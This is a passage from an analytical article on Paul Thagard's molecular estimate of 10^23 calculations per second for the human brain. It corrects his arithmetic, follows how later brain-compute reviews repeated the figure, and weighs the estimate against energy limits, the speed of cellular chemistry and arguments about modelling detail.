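# Paul Thagard's molecular estimate of the brain's computing power

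## Thagard's case against counting only synapses

Estimates of the brain's computing power give the number of elementary operations a brain performs each second, or the number a computer would need to perform to do the same work. John von Neumann made one in 1958. The usual method counts the signals that pass between nerve cells and gives about 10^12 to 10^17 operations per second, according to the survey in Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The philosopher Paul Thagard, in *How Molecules Matter to Mental Computation* (2002), objected that such counts ignore the brain's chemistry. He suggested that if proteins and hormones also take part in the computation, the brain may perform on the order of 10^23 calculations per second, at least a million times more.

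### Neurons, synapses and operations per second

The brain holds about 86 billion neurons, cells that specialise in sending and receiving signals, and roughly as many cells of other kinds. When the voltage across a neuron's outer membrane reaches a threshold, the neuron fires. A brief electrical pulse, or spike, travels down a long fibre to the synapses, the neuron's junctions with other cells. At most synapses, the spike triggers the release of small molecules called neurotransmitters, which cross a thin gap and bind to receptors on the next neuron. The receptors cause channels in the membrane to open, and charged atoms flow through, making the next neuron slightly more or less likely to fire. Receptors and channels are both proteins, the large molecules that carry out most of a cell's functions.

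A neuromodulator is a chemical, such as a hormone, that changes how neurons respond without passing through a synapse. It may drift through the fluid between cells or travel in the blood, and it can reach many neurons at once.

Even the textbook picture of the brain is partly chemical. Modellers usually reduce the chemistry of a synapse to one number, the synaptic weight, which stands for the expected effect of a spike on the next neuron. The dispute is over how much of the chemistry that number leaves out.

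Computer speed is commonly measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one operation is a single addition, multiplication or similar step on decimal numbers. Brains don't obviously perform such steps, so a FLOP/s figure for a brain needs interpretation. Carlsmith compares the problem to asking how many bricks are equivalent to a steel bridge. That question has no answer until "equivalent" is defined. A FLOP/s figure could mean the computing power sufficient for a machine to do what the brain does, though a better-designed machine might need less. It could also mean the computing power needed for a machine that works the way the brain does, which depends on how close the likeness must be. Thagard writes of "calculations per second" without choosing between these readings. The choice matters because any faithful model of the brain might have to include molecules that a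 machine with the same abilities could do without.

### Counting spikes

There are decent reasons to count only spikes. One is that a fast synapse has its effect in under two milliseconds, while slower chemical signals take seconds and some last for hours or days. The brain presumably uses the fast signals for anything it does in half a second, such as recognising a face. Slow chemistry can set the conditions but can hardly transmit the information. Another reason is that simple models have done well. Networks of units that add up weighted inputs can in principle compute anything a digital computer can, and Thagard grants that they account for a range of human cognitive functions.

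How far this settles the matter depends on which side has the burden of proof. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and found that some take the successful simple models as their default and ask for evidence that anything more is necessary. Others start from the full biological complexity and want evidence before they drop any of it. Neuroscientists could not yet say which default was right. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, yet as of 2020 nobody had built a simulation that behaves like the worm across a wide range of situations, so a wiring map is evidently not enough. The missing part could be the chemistry that interests Thagard or just the strengths of the connections, which the map does not give.

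The estimate that Thagard chose as his target appears in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The arithmetic is older than the book. Kurzweil had already set it out in *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence* (1992), a column for *Library Journal*:

10^11 neurons × 10^3 connections per neuron × 200 calculations per second = 2 × 10^16 calculations per second

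The number of neurons is about right. A thousand connections each is at the low end of what other writers assume, and some use ten thousand. The factor of 200 is closer to a ceiling than to an average: it fits a neuron that fires again as soon as it has reset, which Kurzweil later put at five milliseconds. Several other estimates assume between one and ten spikes per second. With five in place of 200, Kurzweil's total falls to 5 × 10^14. (Thagard gives the total correctly in words, as twenty million billion, but then puts its magnitude at 10^15, which is too low by a factor of twenty.)

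Kurzweil used the number to predict when machines would match the brain's capacity. In 1992 he compared it with the speed of a specialised neural computer, the Ricoh RN100, which handled 128 million connections per second, about 150 million times too slow. He expected a personal machine to close that gap by 2012, but in the 1999 version of the forecast he moved the date to around 2020. He also warned in the column that speed and memory would not automatically produce human-level intelligence, because a machine's organisation matters at least as much and the machine would still have to learn.

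Thagard objects to the basic approach behind synapse-level estimates of this kind. People who make these estimates disagree about firing rates and synapse counts but agree about what to count. As Carlsmith points out, their results therefore do not support one another much, because if the approach is wrong, none of them is a good guide.

### Cells as computers

Thagard begins with a history of models of thought. Alan Turing and others defined computation in the 1930s using the Turing machine, an imaginary device with a tape and a table of instructions. It explains nothing in particular about how people solve problems. Programs that apply rules come closer to the mechanisms of thought. Artificial neural networks capture things that rule-based programs miss, and networks with timed spikes improve on those that record only a firing rate. For example, the firing patterns 10101 and 11100 have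 the same rate, three firings out of five, but may represent different behaviour. In the abstract, rule-based programs and neural networks are no more powerful than a Turing machine, but they are useful because they show how problems are solved. Thagard proposes chemical networks as the next step in the series.

The series is suggestive, but the step to spiking networks brought a specific gain, since one spiking neuron can compute some functions that would take many rate-based units. Thagard has no comparable result for chemistry, showing a mental task on which a model with molecules beats a model without them. The nearest he cites is a study by Upinder Bhalla and Ravi Iyengar, who found that signalling pathways can combine signals over several time scales and sustain their own feedback loops.

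His biological argument starts with cells in general. A typical cell contains around a billion protein molecules of some 10,000 kinds. Receptors on its surface bind molecules from outside, setting off reactions inside that may lead the cell to divide, die or release molecules of its own. Adrenaline, for example, makes liver cells release glucose and heart muscle contract faster. Many proteins inside the cell act as switches. In phosphorylation, an enzyme turns a protein on or off by attaching a phosphate group to it, and one enzyme can activate hundreds of molecules at the next stage. Because many of these reactions run at once, Thagard describes the cell as a parallel computer whose inputs and outputs are molecules.

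He adds that he is not claiming that livers have minds. This remark is a bigger problem for his later arithmetic than he seems to notice, because liver cells are also full of proteins, and measuring computing power by counting proteins would give the liver an enormous amount of it.

Thagard cites results by Marcelo Magnasco, Dennis Bray and Leonard Adleman to show that molecules literally compute. The results establish that molecules can compute, but they don't indicate how much computing a brain gets from its molecules, and their details support him less than his one-line summaries suggest.

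Magnasco argued in 1997 that chemical reactions in a solution can form logic gates, which can be combined into circuits of any size. Thagard reports this as a proof that chemistry is Turing universal, meaning that it can run any program. Larger circuits need additional kinds of molecule, however, and Soloveichik, Cook and colleagues objected in *Computation with Finite Stochastic Chemical Reaction Networks* that Magnasco had shown only finite circuits. They proved in 2008 that a fixed set of chemical species can run any program with a chance of error that the designer can make as small as desired but never zero. The computer scientist Luca Cardelli, quoted in Baez's *Network Theory (Part 26)* (2013), calls such systems "almost" Turing-complete. He notes that molecules able to form chains of unlimited length, as DNA can, remove the restriction, because a chain can serve as a Turing machine's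 tape.

Thagard's qualitative point survives that correction, but another part of the proof poses a problem for counting each molecule as a processor. The scheme of Soloveichik and colleagues stores information in the number of molecules of each species, and the total grows exponentially with the memory that the computation needs. A count that can run up to a billion stores only about thirty bits, so a billion molecules used this way are far from equivalent to a billion processors.

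Bray's *Protein molecules as computational elements in living cells* (1995) is the most relevant of the three to the brain. A protein with two phosphorylation sites works like an AND gate if it is active only when both sites carry a phosphate, and like an OR gate if a phosphate on either site is enough. CaM kinase II, an enzyme abundant at synapses, is more sophisticated. It responds to the size, number and frequency of calcium pulses and can lock itself into an active state, and Bray reports that it may help synapses change with experience. Proteins are also fast enough to compute, since an ion channel can change state in less than 50 microseconds.

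Thagard also takes from Bray the claim that researchers can train proteins like a neural network. That training took place in a computer simulation of two receptors and one target protein, with seven adjustable reaction rates. The program changed the rates at random and kept the changes that brought the circuit's response closer to a chosen curve. Thagard leaves out Bray's caveat that many proteins build structures, produce movement or break down unwanted molecules, and that it is "inappropriate" to liken these to computing devices. Bray doesn't estimate what share of proteins remains after excluding them.

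Adleman (1994), in *Molecular Computation of Solutions to Combinatorial Problems*, used DNA in test tubes to find a route through seven points, along one-way links, that enters every point exactly once. He assigned each point a random DNA sequence of twenty letters, made a strand for each link from the sequences of the points at its two ends, and let the strands join up into random routes. He then filtered out every route that failed the conditions. The experiment took about seven days. By his estimate, the joining step alone involved about 10^14 operations, though a person can solve the puzzle by looking at the diagram. He had used far more DNA than such a small puzzle required, and he thought the method could handle larger ones. But he left open whether so many operations would be useful for real problems, and the same doubt applies to any attempt to estimate a brain's computing power from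 its molecular events.

### What chemistry does to a network

Thagard argues that chemistry alters the processing inside each neuron, the pattern of influence between neurons, and the timing of the whole network.

An incoming signal can start a chain of reactions inside a neuron. Neurotransmitters, hormones and growth factors are the first messengers. They prompt the cell to produce a second messenger, such as the small molecule cyclic AMP. The second messenger activates the third messengers, which are kinases, the enzymes that carry out phosphorylation. The kinases phosphorylate other proteins, the fourth messengers, which change how easily charged atoms cross the membrane and which proteins the cell makes. As a result, the neuron may fire at a different rate or in a different pattern even though its synaptic input is the same.

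Thagard argues that chemicals also affect how neurons are connected. Each major neurotransmitter has its own pathways through the brain, such as dopamine's for coordinating movement and serotonin's for regulating emotion, and Thagard sees these pathways as a coarse wiring diagram. Other chemicals create links that a wiring diagram doesn't show. A neuron in the hypothalamus can release a hormone that travels to the adrenal glands, which release further hormones that travel back and alter the firing of quite different neurons. Nitric oxide, a gas, diffuses out of a neuron and affects many others nearby. Thagard quotes Christof Koch's conjecture that, because of this spread, the unit of learning may be a group of adjacent synapses instead of a single one. Thagard presents this as an expansion of the network, but it could equally count against him, since synapses that have to change together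 give the brain fewer parts that learn independently.

Glial cells, which biologists once thought merely held neurons together, also affect signalling between neurons. They release a factor that makes neurons release neurotransmitter more readily, and calcium waves that spread between glial cells release glutamate, which acts directly on neighbouring neurons. Thagard puts glia at 10 to 50 times the number of neurons, but Carlsmith cites a count of about 85 billion non-neuronal cells of all kinds and 86 billion neurons. The mistake does not affect Thagard's figure of 10^23, which leaves glia out.

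A signal crosses an electrical synapse in a few microseconds, whereas a chemical synapse adds a delay of half a millisecond. Slow chemical synapses work over seconds, and neuropeptides such as oxytocin can act for hours or days. Some receptors are also sensitive to timing. The NMDA receptor opens its channel only if glutamate has bound to it and earlier signals have already shifted the membrane's voltage, so it detects coincidences and makes a simple kind of learning possible. The long time scales support Thagard's qualitative case more than they support a high estimate of computing power, because a model needs very few operations per second to track a hormone level that takes hours to change.

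### From emotion to cognition

Someone could accept all of this and still doubt that it matters to thinking. Thagard acknowledges that there is "little direct evidence" linking the highest-level work of problem solving to specific neurotransmitters or neuromodulators, so he argues by way of emotion.

There is little doubt that chemistry affects emotion. Glutamate can bring on rage and fear, the neurotransmitter GABA helps control anxiety, and Prozac treats depression by keeping serotonin available at synapses for longer. Thagard cites findings from psychology and neurology as evidence that emotion influences thought. People in a good mood categorise things more flexibly and rely more on stereotypes. Antonio Damasio and his colleagues studied patients whose brain damage had cut the links between the neocortex and the amygdala, a region important for emotion. These patients kept their verbal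 and mathematical abilities but made very poor decisions. They also struggled with a card game in which healthy players unconsciously learned to avoid bad outcomes. Thagard concludes that if chemistry shapes emotion and emotion shapes decisions, then chemistry matters to cognition in general.

The inference seems right, but it shows only that a full account of human decision making has to include some chemistry, not that the brain does much of its computing with molecules. Damasio's patients had lost connections between brain regions, and a synapse-level model can represent that sort of damage. Caffeine, another of Thagard's examples, sharpens problem solving by blocking a single inhibitory transmitter, adenosine. This seems to adjust the brain's existing computation rather than add computing capacity.

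Thagard expects rule-based and neural-network models to remain useful, with molecular models supplementing them where molecular detail explains more. He compares models to maps. A world map is enough to show that Italy lies south of Switzerland, but a hiker in the Alps needs a more detailed one.

He also did not equate speed with intelligence. His laptop could compute 2^100,000 in the couple of seconds he took to reach 2^5, but it lacked the programming to understand language. He thought the human emotional system, with its loops between nerves, hormones and immune cells, might be too complex for people to program or for their programs to evolve. But he allowed that engineers might build highly intelligent computers for specialized areas by other means, as IBM had done in chess with clever software and very fast chips. Such a machine would not have to match the brain's speed.

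Separately, Thagard thought emotional consciousness was unlikely to arise from the brain's electrical activity alone, because so many chemicals influence emotion in so many ways. He therefore did not expect a computer that reached intelligence in another way to have anything like human consciousness.

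## How the figure of 10^23 was calculated and passed on

Thagard gives his estimate in a few sentences near the end of an eighteen-page article, and the abstract doesn't mention it. After reporting Kurzweil's estimate of 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, he wanted to show how much higher the total might be if chemistry is counted too.

Thagard first estimates the number of processors, counting proteins instead of neurons. With a billion proteins in a cell and 100 billion neurons, he gets "a billion times 100 billion, or 10^17". He concedes that it may not be legitimate to treat each protein as a processor, but he thinks the number of computing elements must still be greater than the number of neurons.

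He then turns to connections. To Kurzweil's thousand or so synapses per neuron he adds hormonal links, through which one neuron can influence many others. He writes that he doesn't know how to estimate how many, only that the number "must be huge". If it is a million, and if every protein in the brain is a mini-processor, then the brain's speed is on the order of 10^23 calculations per second:

10^17 proteins × 10^6 connections = 10^23

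Both premises are conditional. Thagard had cast doubt on one a few lines earlier, and the other is a guess at a quantity he said he could not estimate. He is less guarded in concluding that computers appear to be much farther from the brain's raw power than Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec had estimated. His reasons support a weaker claim, that the brain has more working parts than neurons and more routes of influence than synapses. That might justify a number higher than Kurzweil's, but not any particular number.

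### Errors in the calculation

The first product is wrong. A billion (10^9) proteins in each of 100 billion (10^11) neurons would make 10^20 proteins, a thousand times more than the 10^17 Thagard printed. His figure would be right for a million proteins per cell, and perhaps he had a million in mind when he multiplied. But he also gives a billion per cell earlier in the article, so the mistake seems to be in the multiplication, not the premise. With the product corrected, his argument gives 10^26.

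Thagard's calculation also omits a rate, which Kurzweil's included. Thagard multiplied processors by connections per processor, which gives a number of connections, but he reports the result as calculations per second. The two are equal only if each connection performs one calculation every second, and he gives no reason to think that it does. With Kurzweil's rate of 200 per second, the corrected total would be 2 × 10^28, a trillion times Kurzweil's estimate.

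That estimate is no better, because the factor of 200 is a firing rate and has nothing to do with hormones. If each hormonal connection instead carried one signal per hour, 10^26 connections would give about 3 × 10^22 calculations per second, slightly below the number that Thagard printed. The totals from these two rates differ by a factor of 720,000, and the article gives no basis for choosing between them.

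The use of the million is harder to fix. Thagard guessed that a single hormone-secreting neuron can influence a million others, but he multiplied that guess by the number of proteins, as though every enzyme and ion channel had a million hormonal connections of its own. If the connections belong to neurons, the brain has at most 10^11 × 10^6 = 10^17 of them, and fewer if only some neurons secrete hormones. At one calculation per second each, the total is at the top of the usual range for estimates that count signals at synapses. Without the proteins, Thagard's estimate would exceed that range only if hormones acted much faster than they do.

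The table compares these versions. Only the first is Thagard's.

| Version | Processors | Connections each | Calculations per connection per second | Total per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As printed | 10^17 proteins | 10^6 | 1 (implied) | 10^23 |
| Product corrected | 10^20 proteins | 10^6 | 1 (implied) | 10^26 |
| Corrected, Kurzweil's rate | 10^20 proteins | 10^6 | 200 | 2 × 10^28 |
| Corrected, one signal per hour | 10^20 proteins | 10^6 | 1/3,600 | 3 × 10^22 |
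| Hormonal connections assigned to neurons | 10^11 neurons | 10^6 | 1 | 10^17 |

Thagard later reprinted the essay as a chapter of his MIT Press book *Hot Thought*. The reviews that repeated the number cite the 2002 article, so they would not reflect any correction made in the book. A reader interested in the essay's main thesis could easily overlook the number. *Week 6* (2008), a blog post about the chapter, summarises the material on hormones and emotion, and even the comparison of models to maps, without mentioning the number.

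### The figure among other estimates

The people who did notice the number were trying to work out how much computing power a brain needs. *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), written at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, sets out what it would take to scan a particular brain in detail and build a software model that behaves in essentially the same way. An appendix lists earlier estimates of the brain's computing power, converted to FLOP/s where possible.

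Thagard's entry in that list is 10^23. Sandberg and Bostrom summarize his assumptions by saying that the computing elements outnumber the neurons and may even include all "10^17 individual protein molecules". They therefore repeat the wrong product. They keep some of Thagard's doubt about counting proteins but leave out the million hormonal connections, so a reader of the list cannot get from 10^17 to 10^23.

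The only higher estimate in the list comes from the physicist Jack Tuszynski, who put the brain at 10^28 FLOP/s by counting states of microtubules, protein filaments that form part of a cell's internal skeleton. His reasoning is quoted in the notes that Open Philanthropy published with Carlsmith's report. A microtubule consists of rings of paired protein units, and Tuszynski gave each pair 32 possible states. With 13 pairs to a ring and 1,250 rings, he arrived at about 100 kilobytes per microtubule, then a gigabyte per neuron and 10^19 bytes for ten billion neurons. He multiplied this by a billion changes of state per second. His calculation does include a rate, but his storage figure looks too high, because a pair with 32 states holds five bits, which gives only about 10 kilobytes per microtubule.

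Thagard's figure appears isolated, about five orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above the next lower count of operations, 1.2 × 10^18, and five below the next higher one. The gap on the lower side may result from a mistake. Sandberg and Bostrom calculated the 1.2 × 10^18 themselves, for 10^11 neurons divided into 10^4 compartments each, at 1,200 operations per compartment. Elsewhere in the roadmap they say such a compartment takes about 1,000 operations per *millisecond*. If the 1,200 is also per millisecond, the total should be 1.2 × 10^21, and Thagard's figure is less than a hundred times higher.

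Other entries don't match their stated assumptions either. One, under the name Seitz, assumes at least 50 billion neurons with 20,000 shared synapses each and a firing rate of 40 times per second. That comes to more than 10^16 synaptic operations per second, even if two neurons share each synapse. The list gives 2 × 10^12, which is the number of neurons multiplied by the firing rate, with the synapses left out. The list is much more useful as a guide to what people have proposed than as a set of checked results.

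### What it would cost to simulate the molecules

Sandberg and Bostrom also made their own estimates for different degrees of detail. They adapted a scale of eleven emulation levels that the neuroscientist John Fiala had introduced at a 2007 workshop in Oxford. Level 1 represents only the brain's high-level modules, and level 11 goes down to quantum interactions. Each level from 5 to 9 includes everything in the previous level and adds to it.

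| Level | What the model tracks | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Spiking neurons and their synapses | 10^18 |
| 5 | Ion channels, voltages and currents in parts of each neuron | 10^22 |
| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites | 10^25 |
| 7 | Concentrations of proteins, and gene activity | 10^26 |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | 10^27 |
| 9 | Where the complexes are inside the cell | 10^30 |
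| 10 | Individual molecules | 10^43 |

They got these numbers by multiplying the number of quantities a model has to track by the operations needed to update each one and the number of updates per second. At level 8, for example, they divided the brain into 10^16 compartments and allowed a thousand kinds of protein with ten states each, giving 10^20 quantities. Updating each quantity 10,000 times a second, with a thousand operations per update, takes 10^27 operations per second. They called their inputs "quite debatable", and the arithmetic isn't always consistent. Carlsmith noticed that the inputs for level 4 multiply to 10^19, not 10^18.

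Sandberg and Bostrom assigned Thagard's estimate to level 8. Their report therefore contains two numbers for that level, 10^23 and 10^27, and does not comment on the difference. Correcting Thagard's product gives 10^26, which is within a factor of ten of 10^27. This closeness is a coincidence, because he multiplies the number of proteins by a factor for hormonal connections, while they multiply it by a factor for the work of updating a simulation.

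The level 8 model and Thagard's estimate count different things. The level 8 model records how much of each kind of protein is in each compartment and in which state, so a thousand identical molecules in one compartment take no more computation than ten. Thagard counts every molecule separately, which is closer to level 10. Simulating the brain at level 10 would take 10^43 FLOP/s, because the model has to follow 10^25 molecules of all kinds and update them 10^15 times per second. Carlsmith also cites the neuroscientist Henry Markram, who put a real-time molecular simulation of the brain at about 4 × 10^29 FLOP/s. Thagard's figure of 10^23 is low compared with these molecular estimates and high only compared with counts of synaptic signals.

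At the workshop, Sandberg and Bostrom informally polled the participants on how much detail an emulation would need. The consensus seemed to be levels 4 to 6, or 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s. Two participants were more optimistic about models with less detail. Two others thought that elements of levels 8 and 9 might be necessary at first, but expected emulations to run mostly at levels 4 and 5 once researchers understood the basics. Fiala thought that level 4 was the minimum for capturing what is specific to one person's brain, and that it would probably take level 6 or finer to capture everything that ion channels, second messengers and changes in proteins contribute to the computation.

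Thagard's printed number falls within the range that most of the participants favoured, though the corrected number, 10^26, is just outside it. His mechanism is not one that most of them favoured. Someone could accept a requirement of 10^22 or even 10^25 FLOP/s without agreeing that proteins are processors. The computing requirements at levels 5 and 6 are high because the model divides each neuron into thousands of parts and updates every part 10,000 times a second, with chemistry represented as a set of concentrations.

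The poll is weak evidence. The roadmap thanks thirteen participants by name, and Carlsmith points out that strong selection effects probably determined who attended. At least four of the thirteen, including Fiala, also have entries in the list of earlier estimates. The question concerned emulating a particular brain, not matching its abilities.

### From 10^23 to 10^21

Two later reviews drew on the roadmap's list. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, a web page by a group that researches the future of AI, reproduces the list in full. The group warns that it had not reviewed the estimates and that "some do not appear superficially credible to us", but does not identify which ones. The page nevertheless opens by giving the range of published estimates as 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s, with Tuszynski's entry at the top.

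The range is that wide mostly because people were estimating different things. Some entries are counts of synaptic signals, some are estimates of the computation needed to simulate cells, and two are counts of molecular parts. AI Impacts also compared how fast signals cross the brain's connections with how fast supercomputers follow links in a network. Assuming that the brain has the same ratio of arithmetic to communication as those machines, it estimated the brain's computing power at about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Thagard's figure is at least 300,000 times higher.

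Carlsmith's 2020 report is the more thorough review, but its main text wrongly gives Thagard's estimate as 10^21 calculations per second, a hundred times too low. The endnote to that entry, published by Open Philanthropy, quotes Thagard's passage at length, with the correct figure of 10^23. Carlsmith doesn't explain the difference. Tuszynski's estimate also differs between the main text, where it is 10^21, and the endnote, where it is 10^28.

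A conversion of units cannot explain the discrepancy either, because it would have to divide one estimate by a hundred and the other by ten million to reach the same result. A copying error is more likely. The same sentence also lists an estimate by Tim Dettmers, a machine-learning researcher who tried to include the computations inside a neuron's branches. Dettmers got about 10^21, and the endnote for his estimate agrees with the text. His number was probably copied to the other two names by accident.

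The slip could mislead someone who reads only the main text, because Carlsmith thought the brain's abilities were unlikely to require more than 10^21. Thagard's estimate would seem to be exactly at that limit, but his printed figure is 100 times higher and the corrected one is 100,000 times higher.

Thagard's original error survived as well. The endnote includes the words "a billion times 100 billion, or 10^17", which Carlsmith does not correct. This is less surprising given that none of the reviewers relied on the number. Sandberg and Bostrom concentrated on levels 4 to 6, AI Impacts disclaimed the whole list, and Carlsmith wrote that the estimates most worth taking seriously were generally the ones his report goes on to discuss, which do not include Thagard's.

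Carlsmith returns to Thagard in an appendix, with an objection that would apply even if the arithmetic were right. The number of operations a brain performs per second depends on which events one counts, since ion channels open and close far more often than spikes cross synapses. Carlsmith cites Thagard as someone who chose proteins over neurons. "You can't just pick a thing to count, and count it," Carlsmith writes. An estimate also needs the number of FLOPs it takes to reproduce each event and some reason to think that a machine that reproduced them all could do what the brain does, and Thagard's calculation includes neither.

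## Whether the brain's molecules work as separate processors

The figure of 10^23 could be a count of the molecular events in a brain each second, of the operations a computer would need to simulate those events, or of the operations it would need to match the brain's abilities. These numbers can differ greatly. Carlsmith illustrates this with the V100, a graphics processor used for AI that has about 20 billion transistors and a clock that ticks about a billion times per second. Someone who didn't know how the chip worked might count one operation per transistor per tick and get 2 × 10^19 operations per second, but the chip performs about 10^14 FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times less.

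Simulating low-level parts also takes a lot of computation. When programmers simulated the 6502, an old microprocessor, transistor by transistor, the simulation ran a thousand times slower than the original, on a computer whose clock was a thousand times faster. The transistors in these chips all matter, but one step of arithmetic requires many of them to switch, and a machine that does the arithmetic in some other way gets the same result.

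Nobody knows whether the brain's proteins are related to its abilities in the same way. Carlsmith points out that counting parts can also give too low an estimate, because a model at the wrong level of detail might not reproduce the abilities at all.

### The energy budget

The brain runs on about 20 watts, and physics sets a minimum energy cost for some steps in a computation. By a principle due to the physicist Rolf Landauer, erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At body temperature this limit is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. If each of Thagard's calculations erased one bit, the brain would need at least 15 times the power it has:

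10^23 erasures per second × 3 × 10^-21 joules = 300 watts

Twenty watts is enough for at most 7 × 10^21 erasures per second. Carlsmith quotes a somewhat higher limit from Anders Sandberg (2016) of 1.6 × 10^22 irreversible operations per second. Sandberg used 1.3 × 10^-21 joules per bit, which is too low. He may have used the base-10 logarithm of 2 in the formula instead of the natural logarithm, which would give that value. Carlsmith also cites a 2013 calculation by De Castro, which puts the limit for the brain's fast, automatic inferences at 10^23 operations per second. This happens to match Thagard's number, but if those operations are bit erasures, they too would need 300 watts.

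Real molecular switches use more energy than the minimum. In phosphorylation, Thagard's own example of a protein switch, the phosphate group comes from a molecule of ATP, which cells use to carry energy. Carlsmith quotes a figure from the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar of about 20 *kT* per ATP, which is 8.6 × 10^-20 joules. So 10^23 phosphorylations per second would take 8.6 kilowatts, more than 400 times the brain's supply.

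If the brain used all of its 20 watts for phosphorylation, it could carry out about 2 × 10^20 phosphorylations per second. But Peter Lennie estimated in 2003 that the neocortex uses 54 percent of its energy on the resting voltages and spikes of neurons, and another 10 percent on the resting voltages of glial cells. If the rest of the brain is similar, phosphorylation has to share the remaining 36 percent with all the brain's other processes. That is enough energy for at most 8 × 10^19 phosphorylations per second, about a thousandth of Thagard's figure.

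The calculations don't entirely rule out the molecular view. Many changes in proteins use no ATP. An ion channel can flicker open and shut because the molecules around it jostle it, and removing a phosphate group doesn't use ATP either. Landauer's limit applies only to steps that destroy information, so a reversible process could in principle use less energy than the limit. But random jostling pushes a protein back as readily as forward. To carry a signal in one direction, a cell has to use energy somewhere, for example to pump charged atoms across its membrane. Changes that use no ATP may be extremely numerous, but it's doubtful that many are separate steps in a computation.

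Some of the cell's chemistry is also very efficient. Kempes and colleagues found in 2017 that the machinery that assembles proteins comes within about a factor of ten of Landauer's limit, whereas Laughlin and colleagues estimated in 1998 that synapses and cells use 10^5 to 10^8 times the thermodynamic minimum. If all of the brain's chemistry were as efficient as protein assembly, 20 watts would be enough for 7 × 10^20 steps per second. This is far above most counts of synaptic signals, but less than a hundredth of 10^23.

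The energy a system uses is a poor guide to how much computation is needed to simulate it. A glass of still water uses no power, but a computer that tracked its molecules would need an enormous number of operations. So the energy argument doesn't rule out that a faithful simulation of a brain would take 10^23 FLOP/s or more. It limits the computation needed to match the brain's abilities only if a computer can reproduce the useful effect of one erasure with about one operation. Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that matching those abilities takes more FLOP/s than the energy limit suggests, and some of the experts he consulted were quite confident of this, but he doesn't regard the argument as conclusive.

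### How fast the chemistry works

For the brain to reach 10^23 calculations per second, each of its roughly 10^20 proteins would have to perform a thousand per second. Ion channels can switch faster than that, but most of the chemistry that Thagard describes is much slower. Receptors that work through second messengers take effect over hundreds of milliseconds to many minutes. Even gene activation that biologists call rapid takes a neuron minutes. A nerve ending may need about 400 spikes to release a single packet of neuropeptide. If a typical protein took part in one step per second, the total would be 10^20 per second.

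Thagard cites earlier work by the neuroscientist Upinder Bhalla and Ravi Iyengar, but Bhalla's own estimate is a million times lower than Thagard's. According to Carlsmith, Bhalla suggested in 2014 that a neuron performs about 10^6 chemical "computations per second", which gives 10^17 for 10^11 neurons. A neuron with ten thousand synapses would reach 10^6 if each synapse performed a hundred computations per second. Bhalla's number amounts to one computation per second for every thousand proteins, which makes sense if networks of reactions do the computing rather than single proteins.

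A chemical computation isn't a FLOP, however. If a computer needed a thousand FLOPs to reproduce each one, the total would be 10^20 FLOP/s, but any such conversion is currently a guess. Ramakrishnan and Bhalla describe the reaction networks inside cells as the least well understood of the known types of information-processing system, and they expect that understanding them will require different tools from those of electrical engineering.

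Slow chemistry can also depend on fast events. *Understanding molecular signaling cascades in neural disease using multi-resolution models* (Viswan and Bhalla, 2023) describes cascades with steps that last from milliseconds to potentially a lifetime. Some synapses strengthen or weaken depending on which of two neurons fired first, so they have to detect differences of a few milliseconds. The change may last for hours, but a model still has to track the spikes that might trigger it. The neuroscientist Eve Marder told Carlsmith that researchers separate fast and slow processes partly for convenience, and that the two interact in a real nervous system. A model that had to update every slow variable as often as the fastest one would need far more computation.

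### When concentrations can stand in for molecules

Scale separation is the condition under which large-scale behaviour can be predicted without tracking the smaller parts one by one, as an engineer can predict the air pressure in a tyre without following its molecules. If it holds inside neurons, a model needs only the concentration of each substance in each part of the cell. The molecules would still carry out all the computation, but counting them as separate processors would be a mistake.

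The main reason to expect scale separation is that random differences between molecules average out. If *N* molecules in a compartment come and go independently, their number typically varies by about √*N*, or 1/√*N* as a share of the total. That share is 0.1 percent for a million molecules and 10 percent for a hundred.

A smooth concentration is a crude description of calcium in very small compartments. Many synapses sit on dendritic spines, bumps with a volume of around a tenth of a cubic micrometre. At a resting calcium concentration of 100 nanomolar, a spine of that size holds about six free calcium ions. A model can deal with this by keeping a count of the ions and changing it at random with the right probabilities, without following each ion. The release of neurotransmitter is random too. The AI researcher Paul Christiano told Carlsmith that sampling from a suitable distribution would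 take little computation, but the neuroscientist Erik De Schutter thought it an open question whether the brain manipulates this randomness in more complicated ways.

Noise is another reason to think that the finest detail doesn't matter. *Is the Brain a Quantum Computer?* (Litt, Eliasmith and colleagues, 2006), which Thagard co-wrote, points out that measuring spikes to within about a millisecond captures nearly all the information they carry. Synapses release transmitter unreliably, and axons add jitter to spike timing. A molecular event that shifts a spike by much less than a millisecond will usually make no difference. When Eugene Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman altered one spike among millions in a simulated network, the whole firing pattern changed within half a second. But real brains gain and lose spikes at random and keep working, so their abilities probably don't depend on the exact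 pattern, let alone the individual molecules behind it.

Biologists understand a few circuits well enough to check how much detail matters. One neuron that helps locusts avoid collisions seems to use complicated electrical processes in its branches to add, multiply and take logarithms, all of which a computer can do directly. In crabs and their relatives, a circuit of about 30 neurons generates the rhythms of the stomach. Researchers simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of part of this circuit and found that very different cell properties and synaptic strengths could produce similar rhythms. But Marder, an expert on the circuit, notes that the biological machinery also lets it move smoothly from one mode of operation to another, which most models can't do. Scale separation may therefore hold for a particular behaviour but fail for the animal's ability to adjust it.

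It would fail more seriously if the exact arrangement of a few molecules regularly determined what a neuron did, in ways that affected behaviour. For example, two synapses might have the same concentration of every protein but store different memories because the proteins were in different places. Litt and colleagues accept that the opening of a single ion channel can push a neuron over its firing threshold, but they treat such events as noise.

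The forum post *Is the mind a program?* argues that the levels of an evolved system become entangled, because keeping them separate takes energy and a newly evolved mechanism tends to use whatever processes are already there. This may well explain why brains are so hard to model, but it doesn't imply that each molecule matters individually. Evolution also favours reliability, and a brain that depended on the exact position of its molecules would make mistakes whenever they moved.

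### Evidence for computation inside neurons

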